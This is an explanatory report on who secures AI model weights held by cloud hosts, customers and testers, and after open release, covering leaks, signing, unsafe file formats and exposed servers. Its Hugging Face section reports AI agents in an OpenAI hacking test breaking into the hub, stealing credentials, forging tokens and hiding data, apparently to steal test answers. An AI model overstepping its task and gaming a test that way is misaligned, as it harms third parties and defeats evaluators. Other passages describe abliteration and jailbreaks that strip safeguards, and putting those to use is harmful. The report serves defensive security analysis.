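A developer preparing for SL5 on its own premises must also consider copies of its weights held elsewhere. Closed weights leave the developer's machines when a cloud platform sells access to the model, when a bank or ministry runs the model in its own data centre, and sometimes when outsiders test it. A host is another organisation that runs the model on machines it controls. The developer still owns the weights, but the host is responsible for many of the controls on them.

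Contracts and news reports often use "access" to mean either use of a running model or access to its weights, though many outsiders never need the weights. Someone who can use the running model can misuse or distil it until somebody closes the account, while someone with access to the weights can take a copy that nobody can switch off.

### Who controls what

The table shows typical arrangements, although contracts vary.

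| Setting | Building and machines | Keys to the weights | Staff near the weights | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rents cloud machines and runs the model itself | Cloud provider | Usually the developer | Both | Developer logs use; provider logs its own staff |
| Cloud platform serves the model | Platform | Usually the platform | Platform | Platform |
| Customer runs the model on its premises | Customer | Customer, or the developer if the hardware allows | Customer | Customer, which may forward some |
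| Government network | Government | Usually the government | Cleared staff and contractors | Government; often classified |
| Tester uses the running model | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer or its cloud provider | Developer sees requests; tester sees the test environment |
| Tester receives the weights | Tester | Usually the tester | Tester | Tester |

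Cloud platforms are probably the most common setting. Google Cloud, for example, sells Claude and Mistral models as a managed service, so its customers don't run the machines themselves. On-premises hosting is newer for the most capable closed models. In April 2025, Google announced that companies would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres, on NVIDIA hardware with confidential computing. A company that does this may rent space in someone else's building, in which case another party controls physical access.

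Government hosting can be more secure than the developer's own. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has armed guards and can clear its staff for secret work. But if a government disconnects the host's network from the internet, the developer can't receive live logs or withdraw a key remotely, so the host's own security has to be sufficient.

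### A rule for two parties, applied to three

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under a "shared-responsibility model". Amazon's cloud company, AWS, protects the infrastructure, while customers control the content they put on it and configure the services they use, according to AWS's *Data protection*. AWS is therefore at fault if a burglar steals a disk from the data centre, but the customer is at fault if it accidentally gives every employee permission to read a secret file.

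This works for a developer that rents machines to run its own model, because the developer is the customer. It works less well when AWS serves the model to others through Bedrock, its platform for AI models. That arrangement involves three parties, and the customer's "content" is its prompts and the model's answers, not the weights.

AWS says the Bedrock team owns and runs one "Model Deployment Account" per developer in each region where Bedrock operates. After the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into the account, which the developer cannot access. AWS refers to "model" and "software" rather than weights, but it could not serve a model without its weights. AWS therefore handles both physical security and access permissions, which are usually split between the cloud provider and its customer.

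The arrangement protects customers because the developer can't read their prompts, but the developer can't read Bedrock's logs either. If an AWS employee copied the weights, the developer would have to rely on AWS to notice and report it, unless a private agreement provides otherwise. Offering a model in ten regions could put its weights in ten accounts, all run by the same team, so one mistake in that team's rules might expose every copy.

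AWS has tried to reduce the risk from its own staff. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a newer serving system gives the company's operators no technical means of reaching customer data, and signed hardware attestation backs the services in it that handle weights. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* claims "industry-leading" protection for weights, a phrase that doesn't specify which attackers the protection would stop. If AWS supplies the hardware and also checks the signatures, attestation protects the weights much better from a dishonest AWS employee than from AWS itself or a government that can compel it.

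### Dividing the controls

A developer and its host can avoid some of these problems by agreeing who is responsible for each control before the developer transfers the weights. A customer that runs the model on its own premises takes on the host's duties as well as its own.

| Control | Developer | Host | Customer | Where the duty can fall between two parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of copies | Keeps the full list | Reports every copy | – | Developer and host: automatic backups |
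| Physical security | Sets a minimum | Guards rooms and racks | – | Host and landlord: maintenance visits |
| Keys to the weights | Decides who holds them | Protects any it holds | – | Developer and host: old recovery keys |
| Staff access | Sets the vetting standard | Vets and approves staff | – | Host and its contractors: who vets temporary staff |
| Software updates | Fixes the model's code | Fixes the operating system and firmware | Updates its own applications | Developer and host: updates that need both |
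| Egress limit | Estimates normal output | Enforces the limit | – | Developer and host: who notices unusual traffic |
| Logins to the running model | Decides who may use a restricted model | Checks credentials | Protects them and removes leavers | Host and customer: a contractor whose job has ended |
| Misuse monitoring | Defines misuse | Checks its own traffic | Chooses log settings | Developer and host: campaigns across several hosts |
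| Incident response | Withdraws keys, warns other hosts | Isolates machines, keeps evidence | Reports stolen logins | Developer and host: when the deadline for notice starts |
| Deletion | Stops releasing keys | Erases copies and backups | – | Developer and host: backups kept after the contract ends |

A security fix can be installed late even when the developer and the host each finish their part within the time allowed. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a company has 21 days to update production systems. If the host waits 14 days for the developer to confirm that the model works with the fix, then takes another 14 to install it, the flaw stays open for 28 days.

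Duties can also be overlooked in testing. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reported that a single outside partner had built all four cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. The tests were not properly isolated, though no weights were involved. When a tester does hold weights, the contract has to specify whether the developer or the tester checks that the machine is offline.

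### The dispute over Bedrock's logs

Responsibility for logs can also change after a model goes on sale. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, AWS told customers that Anthropic required AWS to retain all traffic for 30 days so that Anthropic could detect misuse that isn't visible in any single exchange. If customers agreed, their data would leave AWS's security boundary.

Securosis, a security research firm, objected that anyone with a suitable key could accept these terms for a company's whole account with one command, before its security team knew the option existed. AWS did not publish the rule that would have blocked this until later. Securosis accepted that customers should own the setting, but thought AWS had given them no chance to protect it. It also noted that AWS and Anthropic gave different answers about where the data would be.

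By October the terms had changed. AWS's *Data retention* says that AWS itself keeps the prompts and answers for Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and doesn't share them with Anthropic. Software checks all this traffic, and AWS staff may review what it flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Anthropic also plans to let customers keep such logs in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

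Those keys protect the customer's text, not the weights. But the change matters for distillation, because Anthropic can no longer see the part of a copying campaign that passes through AWS unless AWS reports what it finds.

### What a developer can enforce from a distance

The strongest control a developer can keep is the decryption key. The developer sends the host encrypted weights and runs the key service itself, so only hardware and software that pass its attestation check receive the key.

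Withdrawing the key later is harder, because a machine already running the model has the weights in its memory. Refusing the next request for a key has no effect until that machine restarts. The developer can instead write the approved software so that it erases the weights unless it receives a new signed permission at fixed intervals. With a 24-hour interval, a developer that ends the arrangement waits at most a day for the weights to be erased. However, a long failure of the developer's key service would also stop the model at every host.

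The developer can get reliable logs in much the same way. The approved software numbers and signs each entry before sending it, so the developer can tell if the host alters an entry or removes one from the middle. The host can still cut the connection, but the developer can withhold the next permission if the logs stop arriving. The logs cover only events that pass through the approved software, so a technician who opens the machine and attaches a probe would leave no entry.

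None of this helps once somebody has decrypted the weights and saved a readable copy.

### What it can only require by contract

Other protections depend on the host doing what it agreed to do. A developer can require background checks on the host's staff, but it usually can't see the results, and privacy law may limit what the host can collect or pass on.

The weights' owner can ask for audits, although large cloud providers generally give customers an outside auditor's report instead of letting each one inspect the building. Such a report covers the provider's general security and may not cover the account that holds the weights. *AI Security Priorities* ranks better protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance. The agenda discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such assessments.

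A contract can require the host to report an incident within, say, 24 hours. That period normally starts when the host discovers the incident, so a host that monitors badly can miss a theft for a year without breaking the rule. Its lawyers may also want to confirm the incident before they tell anyone. The developer should therefore ask for notice of *suspected* unauthorised access, and for the right to see the evidence.

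A host's promise to delete the weights is the hardest to check, because the host can prove that it erased a particular disk but not that no other copy exists. If the weights were only ever readable inside protected hardware, destroying the keys achieves most of what deletion would. Otherwise, the developer gets a signed certificate of deletion and the right to sue for damages, though a lawsuit won't recover the weights.

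### Two leaks by approved recipients

Meta and Mistral both lost control of weights that they had chosen to hand over.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence barred commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anybody download the weights from other users' computers. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its decision to share the models with researchers.

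Meta had checked who applied, but it had no technical control over the files after they were downloaded. It couldn't revoke access or log what recipients did with them. It could send takedown notices to websites, but these didn't affect copies on private machines.

The Mistral leak began in late January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. Users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers.

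Someone had also shrunk the leaked copy by rounding its weights. Rounding 70 billion weights from 16 bits to 5 cuts the files from 140 gigabytes to about 44, which fit on a cheap USB stick. Mensch added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's origin. A developer that marks each customer's copy differently can work out whose copy leaked. The risk of being traced may deter a careful employee, but not a state that keeps the model to itself.

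Nobody had to break into either company, because the recipients were allowed to hold readable files. Releasing decryption keys only to attested hardware might have prevented both leaks, but such hardware for AI models was barely available in early 2023. This restriction would also have limited LLaMA's researchers, many of whom wanted to inspect and modify the weights.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

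The incident with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 involved the running model. Anthropic considered the model dangerous in the hands of hackers and limited access to about 40 companies, which were to use it to find and fix flaws in their software. Some could reach it through Google Cloud. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google executive, announced on 7 April that Google Cloud was offering the model to selected customers.

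A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited documents and an unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this person supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's credentials. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks (The Decoder, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*).

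Quiroz-Gutierrez's article describes people using the model, not copying it, so the word "leaked" in its headline is misleading. In a statement included in CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating access through a "third-party vendor environment" and had detected no compromise of its own systems. *Closing the AI Security Gap* nevertheless calls the incident a reported breach of Anthropic's systems.

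It is unclear who ran the vendor environment. *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, an AFP account carried by Daily Sabah, describes it as a computer system reserved for Anthropic's outside vendors, which suggests that Anthropic ran it. Anthropic's own phrase could equally mean a system that belonged to a vendor. If Anthropic ran the system, it should have restricted and monitored the contractor's account, a duty it shared with the vendor if the system was the vendor's.

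Either way, guessing a location should not have been enough to gain access. A system that applied least privilege would have checked whether the contractor's credentials covered this model and refused the request if they didn't.

The contractor incident in Anthropic's August risk report is probably the same one, since the timing matches, although the two accounts differ on how the contractors got in. If so, an outside tip revealed the problem, and neither Anthropic's monitoring nor a vendor's seems to have flagged it. Once Anthropic knew, it could cut off access, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA.

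David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such an incident was bound to happen because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. This is reasonable as a claim about access to the running model. He also concluded that China must already have got in, but that is a guess. Even if he is right, a spy using a stolen login would get the model's answers, not its weights.

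### Is a model only as secure as its weakest host?

The critics who argued that Anthropic was failing its own security commitments said, in effect, that its weights are only as secure as the least secure cloud company that holds them. This is close to true for an attacker who can compare hosts and choose the easiest. If four hosts meet SL4 and a fifth meets SL2, a capable criminal group will target the fifth, because a full copy of the weights is equally useful whichever host it comes from.

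If attackers don't always target the weakest host, the total risk of theft is higher than that host's risk alone, because every host adds some. Suppose that four hosts each have a 1 percent chance of losing the weights in a year, a fifth has a 5 percent chance, and these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 8.7 percent. Dropping the fifth host cuts it to 3.9 percent. With 20 hosts at 1 percent each, it is 18 percent, even though no host is especially weak. A developer should therefore consider how many hosts it uses as well as how secure the weakest one is.

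Attested hardware can make the claim too pessimistic. Suppose an attacker has a 5 percent chance of taking over the weakest host's administrator accounts, but finds only encrypted weights there and has a 10 percent chance of defeating the protected hardware. The risk at that host falls to 0.5 percent, lower than at the other four.

Confidential computing protects the weights only if the developer, not the host, holds the keys and checks the signatures, and if the approved software can't output the weights. The hardware must also resist attacks by people with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to read the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD processors. They extracted keys that the machines use to sign attestations, and showed that this could undermine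 NVIDIA's confidential computing too. A host with such a key could pass off another machine as approved hardware and receive the weights in readable form.

Attested hardware therefore helps most at a host whose physical security is trustworthy but whose administrators are not, such as a well-run data centre whose software someone has compromised. It helps least on the premises of a customer that might want the weights for itself. A flaw in one maker's chips could also expose the copies at every host at once. A developer that doubts a host's physical security can still let the host use the model over a network, or give it the weights of a less capable model whose theft would do less harm.

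## Who is responsible for security once weights are public?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer supervise the machines that host them or withhold the keys to them. RAND's observation that guarding any particular copy is then pointless applies only to confidentiality. Someone may still alter the files or pass off different files as the developer's, attackers may break into the machines that run the model, and people who have the weights may misuse them.

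Confidentiality can also become important again. If a hospital fine-tunes a public model on patient records, the new weights may reveal some of those records, so the hospital needs most of the access controls that a closed-weight developer uses.

### One model and five roles

An open-weight model can pass through several organisations before anyone uses it. Z.AI, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, developed GLM-5.2 and published its weights on Hugging Face, a hub that distributes models. NVIDIA published a smaller version that stores the weights in a 4-bit format. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran NVIDIA's version on its own servers to investigate a break-in, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

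The table shows a sensible way to divide the security work for this model. Hugging Face appears in it three times.

| Role | Who | Files | Machines | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Z.AI | Signs the original; documents its tests | Protects its signing key | Decides whether to publish |
| Hub | Hugging Face | Prevents unauthorised changes; removes impostors | Protects its servers and publishers' accounts | Removes listings that break its rules |
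| Modifier | NVIDIA | Checks the original; signs and documents the new version | Protects its signing key | Retests the safeguards |
| Host | Hugging Face | Verifies the files before loading them | Requires logins; installs updates; isolates the model | Monitors its own users |
| User | Hugging Face's security staff | Choose the right version | Protect their logins | Answer for what they do with the model |

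A host of a closed model signs a contract with the developer, but anyone can download GLM-5.2 without speaking to Z.AI. The US National Security Agency wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, for organisations that run AI systems built by others. It tells them to require a threat model from the main developer. A company that downloads public weights can't require anything from the developer, so it has to rely on what the developer has published or choose another model.

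The agencies therefore assign most of the work to the organisation that runs the model. Newer guidance on AI supply chains, from March 2026, does much the same. The publishers of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations* include agencies from Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and elsewhere. According to NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, each organisation has to decide which measures come first.

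### What a signature proves

The simplest way to check a downloaded model is to calculate its checksum and compare it with the one the developer published. But if the checksum is on the same page as the file, an attacker who can edit the page can replace both.

A digital signature is harder to fake because creating one requires a private key, which the publisher can keep elsewhere. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, developed by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.

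The publisher's software calculates a fingerprint for every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It lists the fingerprints in a manifest, signs the manifest, and stores it in a separate file so that the model doesn't change. The user's software recalculates the fingerprints, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature using the publisher's public key. Signing all the files together prevents an attacker from combining genuine weights with an altered configuration.

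Users also have to know whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed Granite models to check for one specific IBM email identity. If users accepted any valid signature, an impostor could sign a malicious model with their own key and the model would pass the check. Users should get the expected identity from somewhere the impostor doesn't control, such as the developer's website.

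A signature can't verify weight files that have been modified since they were signed. NVIDIA changed the files when it reduced GLM-5.2 to 4 bits, so a signature on Z.AI's originals can't verify NVIDIA's version. NVIDIA describes signing each model version in the OMS format, but its signature would show only that NVIDIA published the smaller version, not that it started from Z.AI's genuine files. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add information such as training data sources and model version to the signed record. This would help, but the publisher would still be vouching for its own claims.

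In a draft proposal for an internet standard, Sharif notes that current signing tools cover stored files but not the origin of the training data or the model's later outputs. A valid signature proves that somebody with the publisher's key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe. If Z.AI itself had trained GLM-5.2 to misbehave when it saw a secret phrase, Z.AI's signature on the model would still be valid.

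### Files that run code

Opening a file of weights can run a program in some formats. Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can include function calls. In a serialization attack, an attacker adds an instruction that runs commands on the user's machine as soon as the user loads the file.

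The safetensors format prevents this by storing only data, with no instructions to run. The file begins with a header that gives the name, type, size and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. A flaw in the program that reads the file could still cause security problems. TechInformed reports that the March 2026 guidance recommends secure file formats, hashes, signatures and a registry of verified model versions.

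A safe weights file can come with unsafe Python code, which users may run without reading. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), drawing on research by the security firm HiddenLayer, describes a Hugging Face repository that posed as OpenAI and contained a malicious Python loader. The repository recorded about 244,000 downloads before it was removed in May 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions advised anyone who had installed the package to isolate the machine and replace every password, login token and cryptocurrency wallet key on it.

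Download counts include repeated and automated downloads, so there may be far fewer victims than downloads. Still, the attacker didn't need to break into OpenAI or alter any of its models. Checking the signature against OpenAI's identity would have exposed the fake, but only to users who knew that OpenAI signed its releases and ran the check.

### Scanning, testing and documentation

The NSA and its partners advise organisations to inspect a downloaded model in an isolated environment before running it in their main systems. They recommend using an approved AI-specific scanner for this if one is available. A scanner can read a pickle file without running it and flag function calls that a model shouldn't need, such as one that opens a network connection. It may still miss a call that an attacker has disguised.

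Signing and scanning are both needed, because a publisher can sign a malicious file by mistake or on purpose, and a file with no malicious code can still be the wrong model.

Neither method helps much against a hidden trigger phrase in the weights, because no individual number looks malicious. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Researchers can look for signs of a trigger in the model's internal activity instead of trying every phrase, but finding none doesn't prove that no trigger exists.

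Users therefore also depend on what the developer discloses. Useful safety documentation describes how the developer tested the model, which dangerous abilities it found, and how the model behaves without its safeguards. It should also include the fingerprints of the files tested, so users can tell whether the results apply to their copy. Z.AI's results for the original GLM-5.2 may not apply to NVIDIA's version, because rounding the weights can change how a model behaves.

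### Model servers that anyone can reach

A genuine and harmless model can still cause a security problem if its host leaves it open to the internet. Some software for running models accepts requests from anyone unless the host changes the settings.

In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of the requests were attempts to find models or configuration files, or to use stolen API keys.

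One group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an AI hacking agent. The agent was supposed to scan for targets, break into websites, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It had about 74 tools and could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. By running the agent on someone else's model, the group would have avoided paying for computing power and made itself harder to trace.

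The instructions also included a jailbreak because the attackers wanted them to work on commercial models too. Exposed servers are also a problem for closed models, since the same scans find gateways to companies' paid accounts with closed-model providers. But a provider that notices the abuse can close the account, whereas nobody outside the company monitors a model running on the company's own server.

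Other decoys attracted similar attention. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found within three hours. Apparent attempts to identify its abilities began an hour later. Over the following month, the decoy handled more than 113,000 requests, 23 percent of which were aimed at finding or exploiting AI systems. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reported that scanners kept sending that question to a decoy run by the SANS Internet Storm Center. Any working language model can answer it, so a sensible reply indicates that the scanner has found one.

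These numbers show that a host can't rely on nobody finding its server. They measure how often attackers look for servers, but not how often they succeed in attacking them. One scanner can send thousands of requests, and the decoys don't show how many real companies have left a model unprotected.

The host is in the best position to secure a model, by requiring a login and keeping the server off the public internet. The NSA and its partners recommended authentication for model interfaces in 2024. Z.AI can't put a password on someone else's copy of GLM-5.2, but the makers of the serving software could help by requiring one by default.

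### The July breach of Hugging Face

A hub's mistakes can affect everyone who downloads from it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the hub's later technical report, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions instead of solving the challenges themselves.

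The attack began with a malicious dataset. When Hugging Face's servers processed it, instructions hidden in the dataset's configuration ran as code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described two ways that datasets could run code. According to noze's summary of the later report, one of the two only let the agent read files on the server, which was enough to reveal passwords and other secrets.

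The agent then used stolen credentials to move through the company's systems. One credential gave it administrator rights on several clusters because of a configuration mistake. It also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign login tokens, and used it to make valid tokens. Model signatures have the same weakness, because anyone who steals a developer's signing key can make a malicious model look genuine.

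Most models on the hub were already public, so the main concern is whether the agent changed any of them. Hugging Face found no evidence that it had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. The only customer content it found the agent had accessed was five datasets with solutions to hacking challenges. According to noze, the agent also gained write access to the company's code repositories, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes there, and its published software packages matched their expected fingerprints.

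Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that finding no unauthorised package doesn't rule out that the agent could write to the code. The agent seems to have been looking only for test answers, but an attacker with the same access who wanted to reach Hugging Face's users might have tried to alter the software that many of them use to load models.

The reassuring findings also come mainly from Hugging Face, which had an interest in them. It hired outside forensic specialists, but noze noted that no independent confirmation had appeared by the time of the late July report. Users would depend less on the hub's investigation if developers signed their files. If Z.AI had signed GLM-5.2 with a key stored outside Hugging Face, any user could check the current files without trusting Hugging Face's servers. Without a signature, users could compare the files with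 a copy they had downloaded before 9 July.

Hubs also have to watch for people who misuse their services. The agent hid data in public Hugging Face datasets and sent some of its traffic through a public Space. This kind of traffic is easy to miss because a company that blocks unknown websites would probably still allow connections to Hugging Face.

### What a developer can't take back

Hosts and users can verify files and secure their own machines, even if many don't. Preventing misuse is harder because the person running the model may be the one misusing it.

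The developer can't recall published weights, close an account or see how people use the model, just as it couldn't with a stolen copy. If it finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find whoever broke it and take them to court.

People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. One technique, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, which often reveals a pattern associated with refusal. They can then edit the weights to suppress that pattern, using a small fraction of the computing power needed to train the model. According to CBS News, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models, although many may be variants of the same few originals. Peter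 Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

Mindgard also got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to ignore its restrictions without editing the weights. After a week-long process, the model produced instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard, which sells protection for AI systems, said it had told Moonshot but had not heard back. The jailbreak will still work on the copies of Kimi 2.6 that people already have, even if Moonshot trains its next model to resist it.

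Deciding whether to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to control access to the weights. Before publishing, the developer should test the model without its safeguards, because some users will soon remove them. It can also offer the model through an API first and watch how customers misuse it. The developer can still publish the weights later if the model proves safe enough, but it can't undo a dangerous release.

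A model's abilities matter more than its refusals, as a recent dispute over GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, shows. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the open-weight model was good at hacking and had weak safeguards. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.AI, so the claim needs independent testing. If the claim is right, anyone can now download abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Stronger safeguards would have stopped some casual misuse, but a determined attacker could have removed them.

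### What EU law requires after publication

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A licence that barred commercial use, as LLaMA's did, would not qualify.

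The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers still have to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, although publication makes both harder. But under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has to secure a model's weights only until it publishes or securely deletes them. The Code also exempts models less capable than one already available for download from this requirement, which is close to RAND's reasoning about public copies.

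The developer remains responsible for the model when another company builds it into a product for the EU market, unless the developer explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land. The other company is responsible for the product. A developer outside Europe might therefore avoid some duties by excluding the EU market in its licence, although this wouldn't stop anyone in Europe from downloading the weights.

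A company that modifies a model can also take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would have to take more than 10²⁵. The Commission's guidelines (European Commission, 2025) include two ways to estimate training compute, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

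Someone who modifies a model often can't find out how much computing power the developer used. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for this situation. These are a third of 10²⁵ calculations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The overview presents these figures as if they always applied, which would make the threshold far too low for a company modifying a very large model.

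A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to provide documentation, a training data summary and a copyright policy only for its own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

Computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals could take far less than a thousandth of the threshold amount, so someone who made a highly capable model much easier to misuse would probably not count as its provider. The threshold is only "indicative", as Slaughter and May notes, and the underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission might therefore be able to act in an extreme case, but the FAQ gives modifiers little reason to expect this.

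Small modifications can also add up. If one company adds a quarter of the original computing power and a second adds another quarter to the result, neither has used more than a third. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a similar "many-hands problem" for AI agents, in which responsibility is split among the companies that build and deploy them. They argue that requiring providers to disclose information doesn't solve it. The Act also has separate duties for companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, but these won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

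### The open-weights letter and its critics

In July 2026, reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models led to a public dispute about openness. On 24 July, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Palantir, signed a letter defending open weights (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend even though they mostly offer closed models, while Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). PPC Land counted 77 signatories around the time of Anthropic's reply on 27 July. By 3 August, the copy of the letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270.

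The signatories argue that open weights let universities, small companies and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier. Customers can keep control of their data and adapt a model to their needs. The signatories also think openness improves security, because more people can find weaknesses and defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. They warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think this justifies a ban.

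Hugging Face's own investigation is good evidence that open weights can help defenders. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, but added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Closed-model developers could partly solve the problem by giving verified defenders fewer restrictions, though a company under attack may not have time to apply.

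The comparison with open-source software, which the signatories rely on heavily, is less convincing. When somebody finds a flaw in open-source code, others can read the code, understand the flaw and distribute a fix. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Openness also helps most with faults that users want to correct, because a fix for misuse doesn't help if the person running the model doesn't want it.

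In a reply for Anthropic, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or prevent China's government from training a secret model for its army. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

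Amodei disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He worried that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. Software companies can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, so openness could plausibly help defend against hackers and still be a bad idea for models that can design pathogens.

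Both sides have commercial interests. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models, many other signatories host or build on those models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a good reason to want independent tests, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

The main argument against releasing models with dangerous abilities is that a release is permanent. Holding back a model that turns out to be harmless deprives the public of its benefits for a few months, while the danger from publishing a model that can help cause a pandemic lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. The argument is strongest for the first model to have a new dangerous ability. It is weaker if an equally capable model is already public, because withholding a second one prevents little additional harm.

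The signatories and Amodei agree that evaluation should inform the rules, but they would act on different evidence. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Waiting for harm can be defensible with a closed model because the developer can still change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, the developer can do neither, so the most capable models need testing before anyone can download them. Most smaller models would pass easily or, as Amodei suggests, be exempt. He also thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation.
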